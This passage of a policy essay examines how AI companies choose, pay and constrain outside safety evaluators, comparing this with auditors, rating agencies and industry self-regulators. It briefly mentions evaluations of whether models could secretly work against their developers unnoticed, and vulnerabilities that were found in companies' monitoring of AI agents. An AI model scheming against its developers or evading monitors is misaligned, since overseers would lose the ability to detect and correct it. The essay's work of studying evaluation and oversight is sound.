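In September Amodei promised evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted by Townhall. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, he also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence".

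Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

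The worry about leaks is reasonable. In August METR, the non-profit that both companies use, disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may reveal details of the architecture when there is a strong enough reason, and that it encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they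 would with a colleague.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. These terms come close to what Amodei promised.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to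 be agreeable.

Accenture has the clearest conflict. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Yet according to Clubic, Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluations. They argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

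The size of Accenture's fee is unclear. The American Conservative described $1 billion over five years as a payment from Anthropic, but Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety. Even $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could easily survive without the fee. But it may value the joint business much more.

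OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are quite different:

- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.
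- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI is giving the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Thezvi notes that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators.

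Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team and selects which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

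In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, which makes it more important that evaluators can interview them privately.

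The White House Accord doesn't set any of these terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in the accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, but Reuters found nothing in the one-page text about how the reviews should work. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, which may well be true because the accord requires so little.

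### METR's donors and staff

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After Amodei's September essay, David Sacks said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

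METR's funding policy addresses part of this charge. METR says that it is funded mainly by donations, has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier described a less strict policy in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, saying that METR was open to donations from some employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule matters more now that Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich enough to be major donors.

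But the rule doesn't cover outside investors. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, donates. Sacks is right that METR has a link to Anthropic's investors, though METR doesn't publish how much money came through the fund. METR also has many other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

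Hardly any large donor is entirely free of links to AI companies. METR got its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that includes MacKenzie Scott, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Scott's fortune came from Amazon shares, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but that doesn't make her an agent of Anthropic. Tallinn's link is more direct, but showing that he influences METR's findings would take evidence of a large or conditional gift.

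Companies also give METR free access to their models, including what METR calls "significant free tokens" (units of AI use that customers normally pay for). METR could presumably buy some of this with donations, but only the companies can give it access to unreleased models or internal records.

Dependence on companies for access influenced METR's report on the July attack on Hugging Face, which it investigated with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site and eventually extended this to six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the draft, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing,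 but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

Even so, METR has published findings that were awkward for both companies. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR also worked for three weeks on each company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. These reports show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but not whether it would publish something that might put its access at risk.

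Karpf also worries about the evaluators' careers. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies, so the salary gap may be small. But there is still a sizable gap in shares, because Anthropic's staff hold so much unvested stock.

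METR's critics disagree about what its bias would be. Sacks sees the evaluators as part of Anthropic's bid for regulatory capture. SE Gyges, a blogger whom Karpf quotes, complains that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR's stated mission begins from the belief that humanity could lose control of AI, which is likely to make it sympathise with Amodei's case for slowing down but should also make it stricter about Anthropic's own safety failures.

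### A cap on company money

FAR.AI, another safety research non-profit, does charge AI companies for its work. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit developers, or charities acting for them, to 10% of its annual total. It also promises to disclose the fraction it earns from them and to say when paid work has informed its research. It may delay publishing to prevent harm, for instance until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect that company from competition.

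Because of the cap, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income if every corporate client left at once. But it still signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't talk about its tests of unreleased models. The cap is also hard for a specialist evaluator to copy, because one that wants to earn $10 million a year from AI companies must find at least $90 million elsewhere.

Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's earlier rules, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the results. An assessor who wants another contract may still hesitate to anger the client.

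| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | FAR.AI's paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which can often approve individual team members too | The client; FAR.AI's leaders must approve each contract |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic provides access and equipment | Anthropic | Donors in METR's case; terms for the others unclear | The client, up to 10% of FAR.AI's revenue from all developers |
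| Who sets the scope? | METR, within Anthropic's limits on access | Not settled when announced | Agreed with OpenAI in advance | Agreed by contract |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute | Not settled when announced | The assessors, subject to redactions and limits on sources | FAR.AI, except for confidential information |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic, which admitted METR voluntarily | Anthropic | OpenAI; Apollo's and Transluce's terms last months or weeks | The client |
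| What other ties? | Former AI company staff; money directed by an Anthropic investor | A joint business group | METR's, as at Anthropic; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | Must disclose paid work that informs its research |

In every column, companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement. However, Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

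### What happens when the inspected company pays

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required each highly polluting factory to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years.

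The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The old system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then returned to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the centrally paid auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

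Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories they inspected cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone.

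This bias is far larger than in company-sponsored drug trials. One likely reason is that other scientists and regulators can examine a drug trial, while almost nobody had been repeating the auditors' measurements. Embedded evaluation of AI is closer to the Gujarat system in this respect, because only the evaluators can see the evidence.

Credit ratings provide a second case. Bond issuers need a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher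 fees.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds cut into slices with different levels of risk. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, a leading credit rating agency often used its judgement to give the top AAA rating to a larger part of the bundle than its own main model justified. The bundles with the biggest of these adjustments were later downgraded more severely. AI evaluators also rely heavily on judgement, for example when they decide whether a safeguard is good enough.

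The evidence on whether evaluators go easy on future employers is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that rating agency analysts inflated the ratings of companies they later joined. But *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues. An analyst can impress a future employer by being lenient or by being good at the job. AI companies badly need skilled safety researchers, so Karpf may be too certain that evaluators who want a job at one will do poor work.

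Direct evidence from the AI industry is slight. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), two of 15 industry professionals in Ireland and Britain, neither of whom audited frontier models, said that auditors face financial pressure to sign off on compliance.

### The rules for company auditors

Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Together with rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it limits most of the conflicts that AI evaluators have:

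- A committee of independent directors, not the executives, must hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work.
- The auditor may not sell the same client certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and carrying out its internal audits.
- The partners in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
- If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer within a year, the firm can't audit that client.
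- Executives may not pressure or mislead the auditor.
- The audit firm and the people working on the audit may not own shares in the client.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so they can't withhold money from an inspector they dislike. But companies still pay their own auditors.

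Studies of these rules suggest that inspecting auditors helps. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the new board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The case against letting auditors sell their clients other services is less clear. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) linked fees for those services to signs of manipulated profits. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that the fees didn't make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

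### Which remedies could work for AI

A central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. AI companies could pay a compulsory fee to an outside body, which would then hire the evaluators. A fee of 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue would raise about $81 million a year, more than donors promised METR in six months. The fund would also reduce evaluators' reliance on donors who own AI shares. But without a law or a binding agreement, companies could stop paying when they disliked a report.

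Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations because it needs many evaluators who can do the same work. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements, whereas OpenAI's four assessors each have a different speciality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two of them at once would worsen the shortage, since five companies would need five separate teams. Even with a short list of evaluators, an outside body could make the choice instead of the company.

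Even a well-chosen team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR and Redwood had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

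A second team of inspectors could check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported all its incidents or really delayed a training run. But there is no agreed test for whether an AI system will behave well outside the laboratory, so inspectors could not recheck that as an engineer can remeasure a factory's smoke. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test settings.

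A ban on other business with the evaluated company would disqualify Accenture under its present arrangements. This would remove an evaluator with thousands of technical staff from a very small pool, but it would be in line with Anthropic's existing criteria. A rule that evaluators' staff must wait a year before taking jobs at companies they have assessed would also be simple to write. It might discourage some good candidates, and evaluators would probably still recruit former AI company staff, because few other people have the necessary experience.

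Companies could make two of the changes without waiting for Congress. They could let independent directors choose the evaluators, as they already do for financial auditors, and they could copy the SEC's rule on dismissing auditors. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's version. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could still dismiss METR, but METR would have the right to tell the public why.

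## What self-regulation did in earlier industries

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to control their own AI models and to choose who checks the controls. Other industries made similar promises long ago, and researchers have since measured some of the results. Cigarette makers used their promises to mislead the public for decades, but self-regulation by nuclear operators probably made their reactors safer.

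### Why voluntary codes tend to fail

Companies usually start regulating themselves when they share a bad reputation. Few people can tell one chemical company from another, so a disaster at one plant damages every company's reputation. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Companies may also hope to avoid legislation. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, writes that they adopt voluntary rules "in part to stave off federal or state intervention".

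A shared reputation is hard to protect because each company pays for its own good behaviour while all of them benefit. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies. If one spends $10 million on safety, the industry's better name is worth $30 million, or $3 million to each company, so the one that paid loses $7 million. If all ten spend the money, each comes out $20 million ahead, but any one of them could still make an extra $7 million by leaving the spending to the other nine. (These figures are invented.)

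A very large company may pay anyway. A company with half of the industry's sales would get about $15 million of the benefit and would gain even if no other company spent anything. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, think DuPont had this kind of reason to join the chemical industry's code.

The companies with the worst records also have good reasons to join. Membership makes them look like everyone else, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", and after an accident they can argue that they followed accepted practice. After joining, they can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts. If outsiders can't tell the careful members from the careless ones, they learn very little from a company's membership.

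Trade associations can expel their worst members but seldom want to, because they would lose those members' fees and draw attention to the industry's problems. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

Sanctions, inspection, a government regulator and a shared fate can make a code work better. In the example above, a fine of more than $7 million would make cheating unprofitable if every cheat were sure to be fined. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the fine would have to exceed $14 million, and with no inspection, no fine would be large enough. A government regulator can punish companies that the association can't, and the threat of stricter laws gives the association a reason to enforce its code. Companies share a fate when an accident at one could ruin the rest. If preventing an accident is worth more than $10 million to each company,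 each will spend the $10 million even if nobody forces it to.

Some scholars think a code can work with gentler methods. Chief executives may be ashamed to look bad in front of their peers, companies can teach each other better techniques, and managers may come to believe in the rules they have signed. The chemical industry relied on these methods for more than a decade.

### The cigarette makers' research committee

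On 4 January 1954, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. Scientists had recently reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a basic responsibility, "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research into tobacco and health.

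Tobacco companies promised to study whether smoking harmed health, though almost all of their income depended on the answer. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, with a board of outside scientists and a respected geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, as scientific director. But no outsider could make the companies publish what their own laboratories found, or punish them if they ignored it.

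Over four decades the committee and its successor council spent roughly $300 million. Much of it paid for sound research on the biology of cancer and other diseases, which was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused them. In a 1989 survey, the vast majority of the scientists the council had funded said that smoking causes serious and often fatal disease, while the companies were still telling the public that this was unproven.

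Cigarette consumption per American adult dipped around the time of the statement, then rose to a peak of more than 4,300 a year in 1963. In their 1998 settlement with the states, the companies agreed to close the council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Historians and the companies' defenders still disagree about what the signers knew in 1954. Some doctors at the time doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer, and the mouse experiments were new. But a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the research for the company in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm that heavy smoking was related to lung cancer. Even if some executives signed in good faith, the body they created let them and their successors keep calling the link unproven long after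 it had been established.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In response, the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required all its members to take part.

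Members promised to keep improving their record on health, safety and the environment. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no targets for pollution, and each company chose its own goals. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by 2000.

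Researchers could test the programme because the US government makes factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to the association. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

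Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, as the theory predicts. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years, so looking only at the members' own progress would have been misleading.

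Companies that join the code may differ from those that don't. A company might join because it finds pollution hard to reduce, and then its slow progress would be weak evidence about the code's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for factors that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting the plant in question.

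An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with an example. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which covers all its plants. But that pressure doesn't directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. Differences in local pressure between plants therefore help separate the effect of membership from the effect of the type of company that joins.

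By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a member's plant was nearly four years behind where it would otherwise have been. The result assumes that a company doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to its others. But it doesn't support the view that King and Lenox found poor results only because the wrong companies had joined.

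*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. Membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a much smaller benefit of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

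A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while neighbours may never notice a legal release of toxic gas. Companies would then follow the parts of the code that protect them and neglect the parts that mostly protect others. If AI companies behave the same way, they will work hard to stop thieves from copying their models and to stop agents from deleting customers' files, but will have less reason to spend money on reducing dangers that fall mainly on the public.

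After the early criticism, the association made its checks stricter. It had introduced voluntary peer review in 1996, and from 2005 it required certification by independent auditors. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that successful programmes often use outside checks and that his research with Lenox helped improve this one.

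Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and measuring progress, but didn't require the company to pollute less.

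By 2002, laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the auditors may also have had little left to improve. Still, these results are a warning for the White House Accord, under which auditors will check a company's internal controls. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures don't make its models safe.

### The nuclear operators' institute

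In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hold one another to standards above the legal minimum. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry.

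US law gives nuclear plant operators a direct financial stake in each other's safety. If damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every operator in the country has to help pay, whatever its own safety record, up to well over $100 million for each reactor it owns.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, spends roughly two weeks watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's results at a private annual meeting, so a poor rating hurts an executive's standing among people he knows. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and charges more to those with poor ratings.

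When this failed, INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a member with the agency. In one case, the agency inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

INPO also had to deal with members who ignored it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the threat of shame achieved little until 1987, when federal regulators shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

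Reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Over the same period, the reactors' output rose from under 60% of their maximum to more than 85%. Greater reliability was good for profits as well as safety, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO and the government also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's lid.

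Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely if its reports stay private. An advocacy group sued to see reports that INPO had shared with the government, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold them. The public can see the government's inspection reports and shutdown figures, but not the INPO ratings that the executives see.

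### The brokers' regulator and its AI imitators

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American firms that trade shares and other securities for the public. Unlike companies that sign a pledge, nearly all such firms must join by law. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees and fines fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

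Around 2020, FINRA was banning more than 200 people a year from the industry. It also runs a public database where customers can look up a broker's disciplinary record. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used this data and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after an offence, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry. The study doesn't measure how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, but it shows that a self-regulator with strong powers may leave many repeat offenders in business.

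FINRA's predecessor also failed to stop its most powerful members from cheating customers. The problem came to light in 1994 because two academic economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, could study the prices that dealers quoted on the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares the economists examined, they almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. In 1996 the SEC censured the self-regulator for neglecting to police the dealers, and the self-regulator agreed to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

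In 2026, several people proposed an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the supporters. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would test models with help from the industry. Amodei preferred a government agency that could block a model from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

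In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry, with independent experts on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that the companies couldn't see in advance, and it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

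Thomas had proposed the idea in April, and his *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed design. He would make membership in the self-regulatory body compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A government supervisor would set that threshold, because companies would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of outsiders. If the body failed to write an adequate rule on time, the supervisor could impose its own. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money.

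Thomas argues that such a body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never let an ordinary agency do. He also thinks it would be more predictable than the government's recent interventions. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal talks. The government can already pressure an AI company this way, but companies can't easily plan for threats without written terms.

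Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone ahead with a weaker version. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its proposed name. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to run the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

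Without government backing, an industry-run AI body would lack the features that give FINRA its power, because companies wouldn't have to join and could leave if they disliked a ruling. Law professor Andrew Tuch points out in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) that Congress or the SEC backs all of FINRA's rules. The same article says the AI body would need a law to protect it from accusations of collusion. The Nasdaq dealers' behaviour suggests such accusations could be justified.

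Other critics oppose even the full version. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), by former Treasury official Graham Steele, argues that self-regulators should have only a narrow role alongside public oversight. Some on the right want to abolish FINRA itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable, but says an AI version may be worth trying.

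American courts also limit how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A self-regulatory body for AI would probably face a similar lawsuit the first time it tried to keep a valuable model off the market.

### The scientists who paused their own research

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals, might escape and infect people, though nobody had shown that this would happen.

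The signers were asking for a pause in their own field, when the first laboratory to finish an experiment could expect fame and perhaps a Nobel Prize. Few of them had any money at stake, but Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer were exceptions. That November, Stanford applied for a patent on their method of combining genes, which eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. In 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

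The moratorium had no inspectors or penalties, yet no scientist is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

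The voluntary stage was short. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval and lost federal funding as a result. Private companies had to follow the guidelines only if they took NIH money, though many followed them voluntarily.

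No organism of the kind the scientists feared is known to have caused an epidemic or illness in the public. The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s as evidence of safety built up. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Defenders of the pause reply that nobody could have known in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and that it was worth pausing for a few months to find out. The signers were almost certainly sincere but probably exaggerated the danger, so a warning can be wrong even when the people giving it make a real sacrifice.

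Critics also object to the organisers' decision to limit the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. The scientists largely avoided outside control. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none.

### How the AI pledges compare

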